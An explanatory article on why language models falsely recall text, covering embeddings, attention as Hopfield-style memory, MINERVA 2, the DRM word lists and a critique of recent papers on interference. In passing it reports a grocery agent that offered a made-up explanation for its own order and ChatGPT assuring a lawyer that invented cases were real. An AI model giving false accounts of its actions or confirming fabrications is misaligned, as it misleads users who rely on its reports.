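# False Recall in Language Models: How Approximate Memory and Near-Duplicates Produce Confabulation

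## How language models store and retrieve text, and what counts as a false memory

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes report having read a text, source or instruction that they never received. Psychologists call the human version false memory and have produced it in the laboratory with word lists since the 1950s. The usual term for models is hallucination, which also covers many other mistakes. Some researchers prefer the narrower term confabulation for errors that look like invented memories.

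In November 2026, an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) was doing the grocery order for an investor named Matt Smith and put four 18-egg cartons in the cart. Smith asked why. According to his screenshot, reported in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), the agent first said it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list, but the list had no such line. When Smith pointed this out, the agent dropped the explanation and offered no other.

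A screenshot doesn't show what happened inside the model. The model may have misread the photo while ordering, or it may have added the line for eggs only when Smith demanded a reason. Either way, its output described text that was not in the photo.

### Weights and context

A model can draw on two stores. The first is its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next in the training text. What training leaves in those numbers is weight memory. It doesn't store documents separately, because each document slightly adjusts the same numbers that millions of others adjust. A passage that appears very often may survive word for word, but most leave something closer to a gist.

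Context memory is the text a model can read during a single run, such as the question, the conversation so far, attached files, and search results. The model has the exact wording of this text, but it loses access when the run ends unless other software saves the text and includes it in the next run.

Smith's shopping list was an example of context memory. A good example for weight memory is the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes how ChatGPT repeatedly corrected itself at length when users asked for the emoji in 2025. Many people also remember seeing one. The writer Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, guessed that the models' training text may include many people who believe the emoji exists, or that the models may generalise from all the other sea creatures that do have one.

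An outsider can also catch errors more easily when the model recalls text from its context than when it recalls text from its weights. Anyone who has the context can compare the model's version of a line with the original, character by character. The same check on text recalled from the weights requires the training data, which usually only the developer has.

### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

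Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers. A list of numbers that represents a piece of text, whether a word, a sentence or a page, is called an embedding. Training adjusts embeddings so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

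Suppose "sleep" has the embedding (4, 3), "bed" has (3, 4) and "copper" has (4, −3). Think of each as an arrow drawn from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the arrows' matching numbers and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. All three arrows have length 5, so the score is (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96 for "sleep" and "bed" and (4×4 − 3×3)/25 = 0.28 for "sleep" and "copper". A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

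Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, so it can be high even when the texts differ in an important detail. "The dose is 40 mg" and "the dose is 400 mg" share a topic, a structure and nearly all their words, so a typical embedding puts them very near each other, but to a nurse they are different instructions. Items like these, which have almost the same embeddings or wording but differ in a detail that matters, are near-duplicates.

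### Attention and the recurrent state

Most language models read their context through a mechanism called attention. For every token it has processed, the model keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like a label on a drawer and the value like the contents. When the model needs something from earlier in the text, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with every key:

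$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The formula for the weights $w_i$ is called softmax. It turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values using those weights.

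The lookup is therefore soft. If three earlier tokens score 10, 4 and 0 against the query, the best match takes 99.7% of the weight and the result is nearly a clean retrieval. If they score 5, 4 and 0, the best match takes 73% and the runner-up 27%, so the output is a blend. The weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the context fits the query, so the formula cannot return "not found". The rest of the network has to learn to produce that answer.

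Attention is expensive, because the store of keys and values grows with every token. A recurrent state avoids the cost. It is a block of numbers of fixed size, which the model updates at each token and never enlarges. In the simplest version, linear attention, the update adds the new item onto what is already there:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

To read from the state, the model multiplies it by a query. Suppose the arrows from before are shrunk to length 1 and each word stores the value 1, for "seen". After nine words whose keys each match that of "sleep" to 0.96, a query for "sleep" returns 9 × 0.96 = 8.64. "Sleep" was never stored, yet its response is far stronger than the 1 that a single perfect match would return, and the sum doesn't show which words produced it. Current designs handle this better. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent part of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, fades old content and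 overwrites what is stored under a similar key, but it still has to fit everything into a state of fixed size.

Qwen3.5 and some other recent models are hybrids with both an attention store and a recurrent state, so the two can be compared directly. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) reports experiments in which a model processed a context and then answered a question with one of the two stores reset. In some tests, the context contained a small dictionary and the model had to give the value for one key. With only the attention store, Qwen3.5-4B got 89% right and Falcon-H1-3B got 64%. With only the recurrent state, neither got any right. In other tests, the context contained an instruction to answer only in a certain language. The models used the right language 70% and 79% of the time with only the recurrent state,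 but 1% of the time with only the attention store.

Resetting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition it never encountered in training, which could explain part of the collapse. A second test therefore combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another, leaving both intact. In at least 99% of answers from these two models, the dictionary value came from one context and the language from the other, a result that damage alone would not easily explain. Models built only from recurrent states do retain some recall, so the score of zero on exact retrieval does not apply to recurrent states in general. Training a hybrid seems to leave exact retrieval to attention. With only the recurrent state available, the hybrids also accepted words that had never appeared in their context.

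### Recall, recognition and the threshold

Memory research separates two tasks. In recall, a person produces the item ("Which words were on the list?"). In recognition, the person is given the item and judges it ("Was 'sleep' on the list?"). Language models face both. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research in a case against the airline Avianca, and it failed at recall by supplying court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz then asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was a real case. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT reassured him the cases could "be found in reputable legal databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw." This failure of recognition was not independent of the first, because the name *Varghese* was familiar from the conversation itself rather than from any court record. In the order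 on sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge faulted the lawyers, who were responsible for checking the cases.

Recognition is the easier task to score because every answer is one of four types: a hit ("yes" to an item that was there), a miss ("no" to an item that was there), a false alarm ("yes" to an item that was not there), or a correct rejection ("no" to an item that was not there). A hit rate means little by itself, because a model that answers "yes" to every item has a hit rate of 100%.

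Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (2025) lays out the usual picture. Each test item produces a memory signal of some strength. Old items produce stronger signals on average than new ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The person sets a threshold and answers "old" whenever the signal exceeds it. How far apart the curves lie is sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). Where the threshold sits is bias. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, with formulas that *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, a study of word recognition, also uses:

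$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a bias c of 0. If the same person becomes more willing to say "old", the rates might move to 93% and 31%. False alarms have nearly doubled, but d′ is still about 2 because the person's threshold has moved and their memory is unchanged. Similarly, a warning that reduces a model's false alarms may not have improved its memory.

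### The SLEEP list

The standard experiment on false memory for words is named after James Deese, who published the original in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott, who revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Roediger and McDermott built each list from close associates of one word and left that word out. The list for SLEEP, for example, begins bed, rest, awake, tired, dream. The missing word is called the critical lure. A lure is any test item that was never presented but resembles items that were.

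Participants hear a list read aloud, then write down every word they can remember, in any order, with instructions not to guess. They repeat this for each list. At the end, they take a recognition test, marking each word on a sheet as old or new. The sheet mixes words from the lists, the missing words and words from elsewhere.

In the first experiment, which used 12-word lists, participants wrote down the missing word 40% of the time. In the second, which used 15-word lists, they did so 55% of the time. False recognition in the second experiment was higher still. When participants had heard a list but not yet tried to recall it, they called 65% of the real words and 72% of the lures "old". When they had recalled the list first, they called 79% of the real words and 81% of the lures "old". They gave the same answer for only 11% of words from lists they had never heard.

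A hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 11% give a d′ of 1.6, which is a respectable memory. Against the lures, the same hit rate gives a d′ of −0.2, slightly worse than guessing. So participants could distinguish the words they had heard from unrelated words quite well, but not from the one word that everything on the list was related to. Roediger and McDermott also asked people whether they recollected the moment of hearing a word or simply knew it had been on the list. Those who had done the recall test claimed to recollect lures about as often as real words.

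SLEEP is one of many such lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later tested 36 of them in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences in effectiveness, which a single average rate does not show. The most effective produced false memories in 60% of people or more.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) turned the 24 lists into embeddings and counted a word as remembered if it lay close enough to the studied words. At a cutoff that excluded all unrelated words, 58% of the lures counted as remembered, which the paper compares with a human rate of 55%. But 55% is the rate of false recall, and a yes-or-no judgement against a cutoff is recognition, for which the human rate was 72% or 81%. The numerical match is therefore weaker than it looks. The more interesting result is that the lures lie among the studied words.

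Researchers have long disagreed about what the human figures mean. Miller and Wolford (1999) argued that people lower their threshold for words that fit the theme of a list, so many false alarms reflect a readiness to say "old" more than a memory of the word. The raw rate can't settle this, because either a strong memory signal or a low threshold could produce 72%. The same ambiguity applies to any model that outputs "yes" too often.

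### Confabulation and hallucination

Confabulation began as a clinical term. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in patients with amnesia in the nineteenth century, and the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces how later writers came to distinguish spontaneous confabulations from those provoked by a question. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He believes both answers, though the second serves only to defend the first.

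Clinicians define confabulation as a false memory produced without intent to deceive. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, adds that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. It lists wrong items in a memory test as one of four types of confabulation. By that standard, the students who wrote down "sleep" confabulated, though many writers use the word only for patients and call everyday cases false recall.

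Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for using the term "confabulation" for language models. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A language model that invents a court case has perceived nothing, and its error looks more like filling a gap with something plausible. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree with the term but limit the likeness to behaviour. Henry's system for checking his own memories is damaged, whereas a model predicts the next token and may never have had such a system.

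AI researchers have since given "confabulation" two almost opposite meanings. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting ever corrects. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes answers correctly. A detection rate for confabulations under one definition is therefore almost no evidence of the rate under the other.

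In the plainer sense, a confabulation is a confident report of remembered content that is false and made without intent to deceive. This sense keeps the link with memory that made the clinical word attractive, which neither of the other versions does. Hallucination is a much broader term that covers arithmetic errors, faulty reasoning and summaries that contradict their source, none of which need involve a claim to remember anything. "I'm not sure, but it may have been *Varghese*" is not a confabulation, because the stated doubt warns the reader. Even the egg agent is a borderline case, since it only suggested the misreading.

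Two other boundaries are less clear. de Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data, because they consider such a model misinformed. By that rule, the seahorse emoji is a confabulation if models arrived at it by generalising, but not if they learned it from mistaken people, and nobody can tell from the outside which happened. Bernecker's *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) would drop the requirement of falsity. It defines a confabulation as an apparent memory without the right causal link to the past, so a confabulation can be true by luck. Bernecker has a point, because a model that says "yes" to every sleep-related word will be right about "bed" for the same bad reason that it is wrong about "sleep". But a test that compares answers with a record can count only the false ones as confabulations.

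### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for false recall, and more than one may be true. The similarity view is that models confuse items whose embeddings lie close together. The capacity view is that when a memory is too small for everything it must store, accepting some falsehoods as true keeps serious errors to a minimum. The monitoring view is that the model's familiarity check marks a name or text as known when the details are missing or were never stored. The incentive view is that models learn to answer confidently because training and testing reward confident answers more than admitting ignorance.

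## The similarity view: neighbouring items are taken for one another

The similarity view is older than language models. In the 1980s, psychologists built global matching models of recognition. To test whether "sleep" was on a list, a model of this kind compares the word with everything it has stored, rather than searching for "sleep" alone. It adds up the similarities and classifies the word as "old" if the total passes a threshold. A word that was never on the list can also pass if it resembles enough of the words that were.

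### MINERVA 2

Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, describes one of the best-known of these models, MINERVA 2. Every experience leaves its own record, called a trace, even if it repeats an earlier one. A trace is a row of features, each of which is +1, −1 or 0 (unknown). To test a word, the model computes the word's similarity to each trace, cubes it, and adds up the cubes:

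$$S_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_j T_{ij},\qquad A_i=S_i^{3},\qquad I=\sum_i A_i$$

Here $P_j$ is feature $j$ of the test word, $T_{ij}$ is the same feature of trace $i$, and $N_i$ counts the features that are non-zero in either. If nine of ten features agree and one is opposite, the similarity is 0.8. Hintzman calls the total $I$ the intensity of the echo and suggests that it can serve as a familiarity signal, meaning internal activity that marks an item as known whether or not any details are recalled.

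Cubing the similarity values keeps many weak matches from outweighing a strong one. Hintzman compares a trace whose similarity to the test word is 0.8 with others whose similarity is 0.2. Four of the weak traces would add up to as much as the strong one without cubing, but cubing changes the values to 0.512 and 0.008, so it takes 64 weak traces to equal the strong one.

Even when similarities are cubed, a lure can seem more familiar than the studied words. Suppose a list has 15 words, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the lure and 0.36 to every other word on the list. (These figures are consistent if each word is the lure plus its own random differences, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.) A studied word matches its own trace perfectly, which contributes 1, and the other 14 traces add 14 × 0.36³ = 0.65, for a total of 1.65. The lure has no trace of its own, but the traces of the 15 studied words give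 it a total of 15 × 0.6³ = 3.24. An unrelated word scores about 0. The lure is therefore the most familiar word even though it was never on the list, and "sleep" was nearly the most familiar for Roediger and McDermott's students.

In this example, a studied word scores higher than the lure (1.19 to 1.08) when the list has five words, but the lure scores higher when the list has six or more. People likewise make more false alarms to a category as they study more of its members, which is one of the main reasons psychologists take these models seriously. The models also predict more false memories for typical members of a category, because typical members resemble more of the others. *Modeling False Memories with Conceptual Spaces* (Högborg Rosengren, 2025) found an effect of typicality, though with only 33 participants.

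A steeper function than the cube would reduce false recognition of lures, but it would also make the memory bad at recognising items that have changed a little. With the ninth power, the lure's total falls to 0.15 while a studied word's total stays at 1 if the cue is perfect. Real cues are often imperfect. A cue that matches its own trace to 0.8 would contribute 0.51 under the cube and only 0.13 under the ninth power, which is less than the lure's total.

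Hintzman's MINERVA 2 uses the same arithmetic for recall. It responds to a cue with the sum of all its traces, each weighted by its activation $A_i$. Features that the active traces share add up, and features that distinguish one trace from the rest mostly cancel. This explains a well-known result with dot patterns. People learn to sort distorted versions of a few original patterns without seeing the originals. Days or weeks later, they sort the originals about as well as the patterns they studied, or better. MINERVA 2 shows the same effect without storing the originals.

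### Can resemblance explain the human data?

Osth, Zhang and Williams (2026), in *A global matching model of choice and response times*, give the most detailed defence of this account so far. They add up similarities much as Hintzman did, but the total then drives a race between an "old" counter and a "new" counter, and whichever finishes first gives the answer. This lets the model predict how long people take as well as what they choose. It reproduces several findings about word lists, including that longer study improves true recognition without improving false recognition, and that people accept more lures when they have to hurry. They conclude that a single retrieval mechanism is enough.

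The main challenge to that conclusion came from a 2008 experiment by Ballou and Sommers. Some lures resemble the studied words in meaning and others in spelling or sound. Ballou and Sommers found that people who fell for lures similar in meaning were not especially likely to fall for lures similar in sound, which suggests two separate causes. Osth and colleagues reply that people may simply differ in how much weight they give to meaning. In their simulations, a wide spread in that weight cut the correlation between the two kinds of false recognition from 0.94 to 0.55. The correlation for studied words barely changed, because a studied word gets most of its score from its own trace. For the same reason, a lure in a real experiment will rarely outscore the studied words by as much as the lure in the example above.

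The model fits less well when people take their time. When people were told to be accurate, the correlation between the two kinds of false recognition was 0.12, while the model predicted 0.45. When they were told to be fast, the correlation was 0.54 and the model predicted 0.63. A version of the model with weaker storage for the sound lists came closer. Another possibility is that people rely on resemblance for quick answers but also check for details when they have more time, which adding up similarities would not capture.

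### Attention as an associative memory

The attention formula is similar to MINERVA 2's, with softmax in place of the cube. It exactly matches the formula of another family of memory models, named after the physicist John Hopfield.

A Hopfield network stores patterns as valleys in a landscape. A damaged or partial pattern is a point on a slope, and repeated updates move it downhill until it settles in a valley, ideally the one that belongs to the original. The 1982 version could hold only about 0.138 patterns for each of its units, or 138 patterns in a network of a thousand. Later versions made the valleys steeper and could hold far more. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, worked out the update rule for a version whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions:

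$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\sum_i p_i\,x_i,\qquad p=\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

The $x_i$ are the stored patterns (the columns of $X$), $\xi$ is the query, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best match outweighs the others. With $\beta=1/\sqrt{d}$ and a final step that converts keys to values, this is the attention formula. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that attention corresponds to a single update, whereas a classical Hopfield network keeps updating until it settles.

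What makes the equivalence useful is that it comes with theorems about when retrieval works. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its match with itself minus its match with its nearest rival:

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i-\max_{j\neq i} x_i\cdot x_j$$

"Hopfield Networks Is All You Need" proves that, for a query close enough to a stored pattern, the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as $\beta\Delta_i$ grows, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\Delta_i$ measures how separated the pattern is from the others. Well-separated patterns are therefore retrieved almost perfectly. When a few patterns lie close together and far from the rest, the updates settle on a point near their average. When no pattern is well separated from the others, the updates settle near the average of all stored patterns.

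When the three arrows from the previous section are scaled to length 1, the match between "sleep" and itself is 1 and the match between "sleep" and "bed" is 0.96, so the separation of "sleep" is only 0.04. With $\beta=10$, querying the memory with "sleep" itself, a perfect cue, gives 60% of the weight to "sleep", 40% to "bed" and almost none to "copper". If the result is used as the next query, the weights become 52% and 48%, and further updates bring them closer to even. A query for "copper", which has no close neighbour, gives "copper" 99.9% of the weight. For "sleep" to get 99%, $\beta$ would have to be about 115.

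Retrieval can also fail without blending items. *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (2026) analyses a memory of this type that holds random patterns. As $\beta$ falls, the weight jumps from one stored pattern to another, so retrieval doesn't blur gradually. This error is an intrusion, in which a real stored item comes back in place of the right one. A made-up citation that joins one paper's author to another paper's title looks more like a blend.

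Ramsauer and colleagues measured how often a trained model averages like this by counting how many tokens it took to collect 90% of an attention head's weight in BERT, a language model from 2018. (A head is one of the many lookups that a layer performs in parallel.) Most heads averaged over groups of tokens. In the last layers, the typical group was between 1/32 and 1/8 of the text, or 16 to 64 tokens in a 512-token passage. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) proposes replacing softmax because it rules out exact convergence and can leave the memory in unwanted averages.

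But an average over tokens is often useful, for example for representing what a paragraph is about. And the theorem is about keys, which the model computes from embeddings with learned weights. Training can stretch the keys along whatever direction matters for the task, so that "40 mg" and "400 mg" end up far apart for one head even though the sentences around them are almost the same. So a model can avoid blending items with similar embeddings, but only if training has already found the direction that separates them.

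### Word lists turned into embeddings

If false recognition follows from resemblance, embeddings alone should predict which lures are falsely recognised. Ham and Jenkins (2023), in *A Computational Model of Lexical False Memory based on Semantic Distance*, modelled human false memory using distances between word embeddings. *The Geometry of Forgetting* went further by testing an embedding model itself rather than modelling human memory. The model was BGE-large, which was made for document search. At a similarity cutoff of 0.82, 14 of the 24 lures passed (a rate of 0.583).

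In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and also argued mathematically that such errors are unavoidable. The same five people wrote both papers. All five work at the company Sentra, and one also works at MIT. They declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs, whose account hosts the code. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent replication more valuable than usual.

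The match with the human figure of 55% is already doubtful because that figure is a rate of recall, and the match could also be partly due to chance. With only 24 lures, a rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in each direction. The rate also depends on the embedding model. Barman and colleagues found that only 5 of 24 lures (21%) were accepted when they used a smaller model, MiniLM, in a memory built as a graph of linked items.

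The cutoff also differs between the papers. *The Geometry of Forgetting* gives 0.82 and *The Price of Meaning* gives 0.864, although both use the same embedding model and lists and report the same rate of 0.583. Different scoring methods might explain this. The later paper compares each word with the centroid, the average of the studied words. The earlier paper reports a similarity of exactly 1.000 for studied words, which suggests that it compared each word with the nearest studied word, so every studied word matched itself.

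A higher cutoff could have kept the lures out of the earlier test. On the SLEEP list, the lure scored 0.821 and unrelated words averaged 0.672. The lures for NEEDLE, ROUGH and SWEET scored between 0.819 and 0.835. A cutoff of 0.9 would have accepted every studied word on those lists and rejected all four lures. The 0.82 cutoff lets lures through because it was the lowest one that kept unrelated words out, and the geometry did not require that choice. The test does show that lures score well above unrelated words, as the similarity view predicts.

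### The lure theorem

*The Price of Meaning* tries to show that for some memories no cutoff would help. It defines a class of memories by five axioms. The score must rise with the inner product of the query's and item's embeddings (the numerator of cosine similarity). Relevance must depend only on meaning. The embeddings must be the best possible for a limited storage budget. The share of other items within a distance $r$ of any item must shrink like a fixed power of $r$. A lure must lie close to a weighted average of the studied items. The theorem about lures needs only the first and last axioms.

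Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of item $x$, and let the score be $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where the query $w$ has length 1. Let the lure $c$ be a weighted average of the studied items plus an error $e$ no longer than $\delta$, with weights $a_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then

$$f(c)=w\cdot\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\phi(x_i)+e\Big)=\sum_i a_i f(x_i)+w\cdot e\;\ge\;\min_i f(x_i)-\delta$$

The last step holds because an average is never lower than its lowest value, and an error of length $\delta$ can lower the score by at most $\delta$. So if every studied item scores more than $\delta$ above the threshold, the lure also scores above it.

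If three studied items score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, a lure exactly at their average scores 0.88. Any threshold that admits all three studied items is at most 0.84, so it also admits the lure. A threshold of 0.90 excludes the lure but also excludes two of the studied items. If the lure is slightly off the average and its score shifts by at most 0.03, it scores at least 0.85 and still gets in. If the shift can reach 0.05, the lure might score 0.83, and a threshold of 0.835 would separate it from the studied items.

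Cosine similarity can make the problem even worse. It scales every embedding to length 1, but the average of embeddings that point in different directions is shorter. If the average here had length 0.95, a lure pointing the same way with length 1 would score 0.88/0.95 = 0.93, higher than any of the studied items, as in the MINERVA 2 example.

The proof is correct but narrow. It assumes that the score of an average is the average of the scores. Similarity to the nearest studied item breaks this assumption because it is 1 for each studied item and lower for an average of them, which is why a cutoff of 0.9 would have worked in the earlier paper. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a memory that keeps each item separately and looks for the closest match, even one that uses embeddings throughout.

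The theorem's condition also cannot have held for all 24 lures at the threshold of 0.864. Barman and colleagues report that it held for all of them, with an error smaller than the margin by which the studied words cleared the threshold. At 0.864, that would mean all 24 lures passed, but only 14 did. In each of the other ten lists, at least one studied word must have missed the threshold or barely cleared it. The condition may hold at some lower threshold, but then the 58% rate at 0.864 does not illustrate the theorem.

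Barman and colleagues accept that a system with an exact record of what it received can avoid false recall. In their own tests, a chat model with the word list in its context rejected every lure. Keyword search did too, but it missed most matches based on meaning. So the theorem applies best where no exact record is available, as in a database searched by embedding, or perhaps in a model's weights.

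### Forgetting by crowding

Resemblance should also make a memory less reliable as it fills up, even if nothing in it decays. *The Geometry of Forgetting* tested this by storing 1,000 facts with dates spread over 30 simulated days and then querying them on day 30. It summarised forgetting with a power law, $R(t)=a\,t^{-b}$, where $R$ is the share of facts retrieved at age $t$ and a larger $b$ means faster forgetting. Adding 10,000 unrelated sentences to the store as competitors raised $b$ from about 0.009 to 0.460, close to a typical human value of 0.5. With these values of $b$, facts 30 days old were 97% as retrievable as one-day-old facts without the added sentences, and 21% as retrievable with them.

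This is interference, a loss of accuracy caused by other stored items that resemble the one sought. Similar competitors did more harm than dissimilar ones. In a separate experiment with embeddings cut down to 64 dimensions, $b$ was 0.161 with 40,000 competing sentences from the same articles as the targets, and 0.132 with 50,000 from other articles. Merging nearby image embeddings into their averages shrank the store by 62.5%, but new categories then interfered with old ones roughly four times as much.

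*The Price of Meaning* offers a proof that such forgetting has to happen. Suppose each new item has a small probability $p$ of landing close enough to an old one to displace it. After $n$ new items, the old one survives with probability about $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ is one in ten thousand, about 37% of old items survive 10,000 arrivals and fewer than 1% survive 50,000. For any nonzero $p$, retention goes to zero as items keep arriving. The proof depends on the assumption that a single close competitor is enough to displace an item, which is reasonable when queries are noisy but much less so when they are exact.

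The experiment shows that competitors are necessary for forgetting, but not that decay is unnecessary, because the formula that lowered the scores of older facts was applied both with and without competitors. It therefore supports only half of both papers' conclusion that competition causes forgetting and the passage of time doesn't. The close match with the human exponent also results partly from tuning. *The Geometry of Forgetting* notes that its figure comes from a tuned region of settings, and Barman and colleagues chose their decay rate to reproduce it.

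Noise matters even more. Both papers distort the embeddings with random noise that grows with a fact's age. *The Geometry of Forgetting* tested BGE-large at its full 1,024 dimensions, with 40,000 similar competitors, and found almost no forgetting ($b$ = 0.002). *The Price of Meaning* gives a baseline of 0.831 for the same model and number of dimensions, with only 5,000 competitors. The later paper used more than three times as much noise, which is probably the main reason for the difference, though the settings also differ in other ways. A real database has noisy queries, since people rarely phrase a question the way the document does, but it doesn't add noise to its entries as they age, so its rate of forgetting shouldn't be estimated from these curves.

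### Effective dimension

How crowded a memory gets depends on the number of directions, $d$, in which its items can spread out. If the share of items within a distance $r$ shrinks like $r^d$, then halving the distance cuts the number of neighbours by a factor of about 2,000 when $d$ is 11. When $d$ is 158, the factor is a number with 48 digits, and neighbours are hardly ever a problem.

Those are two estimates for the same embedding model. BGE-large has 1,024 numbers in each embedding, but many of them vary together, so its effective dimension is lower. One way to measure it is the participation ratio:

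$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the embeddings along independent directions. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. *The Geometry of Forgetting* reports a ratio of about 16 for BGE-large and concludes that "1,024-dimensional" is a misnomer. *The Price of Meaning* reports 158 from the same formula. Another method, which uses only the distances between neighbours, gives 10.6.

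Barman and colleagues explain that the figure of 16 came from embeddings they had already reduced to fewer dimensions, which removes the many directions with small variance. In the later paper, 95% of the variance spans 404 directions, up from about 18 in the earlier one. They argue that the conclusion still holds because interference happens among close neighbours, which makes the local figure of about 11 the relevant one.

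That argument is sensible, but it fits badly with the earlier experiment, in which forgetting nearly vanished once the embeddings had 128 dimensions or more. Restoring dimensions to the embeddings of the same sentences shouldn't change their local dimension much, so if a local dimension of 11 were enough to cause interference, the embeddings with 256 or 1,024 dimensions should have shown it too. Until someone measures local dimension and errors in the same test, the claim that today's embeddings are too crowded to be reliable remains a hypothesis.

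### Crowding or popularity?

Barman and colleagues also looked for interference inside a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the 14,267 short factual questions in PopQA, without giving it any reference material. For each question, they counted how many sentences in a sample of Wikipedia had similar embeddings. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 such neighbours, 26% with 50 to 200, 17% with 200 to 500, and 11% with more than 1,000.

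This result is weaker support for the similarity view than it looks, because the analysis sorts the questions only by their number of neighbours, and other things vary with that number. One is popularity. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA in 2022, recorded how popular each subject was and found that models do better on popular ones. If obscure subjects tend to have more neighbours, popularity could produce the whole decline. This is plausible, since Wikipedia describes thousands of minor films in nearly the same words. But famous subjects attract more writing, so they might be the ones with more neighbours, and popularity would then be hiding some of the interference.

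The type of question may matter as well. A question about someone's sport has few plausible answers, while a question about a film's producer has thousands. The perfect score in the least crowded group makes this a real concern, because a small model that gets every question right was probably asked very few questions or very easy ones. The paper also reports that 69% of the model's answers belonged to the right category but were wrong in the details. Confusion between neighbours would produce this pattern, but so would guessing, since a model that understands a question about a director will name a director whether or not it remembers anything.

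Comparing recall with 50 and 1,000 neighbours in a model's context has a similar flaw, because adding neighbours also lengthens the text. Qwen2.5-7B retrieved facts from its context almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing facts and almost never with 200 or more, but the drop could come from the text's length rather than the facts' resemblance.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using questions in which a model has to choose between two people. In one, the model must name a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart both fit the first clue and only Stewart fits the second, but the model answers Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data links the label more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighs the clue that rules him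 out. Pairs of keywords that favoured opposite answers were more common when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

To test the cause directly, they continued training three models on 50 pairs of fictional people who shared most of their facts, and varied how often the training text linked a shared fact to one person and not the other. The more lopsided the exposure, the more strongly the fact led the model to the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was large in Ministral-3, moderate in Qwen2.5 and small in Llama-3.2. So similar items do interfere with each other in a model's weights, and frequency helps determine which one the model recalls. Popularity and interference are therefore partly the same explanation, because an obscure fact is most at risk of false recall when it has a famous neighbour.

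It is not yet known whether crowding by near-duplicates lowers accuracy when frequency is equal. A reversed version of Tong and colleagues' design could test this by giving every fictional person the same amount of text and varying only the number of near-duplicates each one has. If accuracy still fell as the number of near-duplicates increased, popularity could not be the reason.

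## The capacity view: a limited memory does best by accepting some falsehoods

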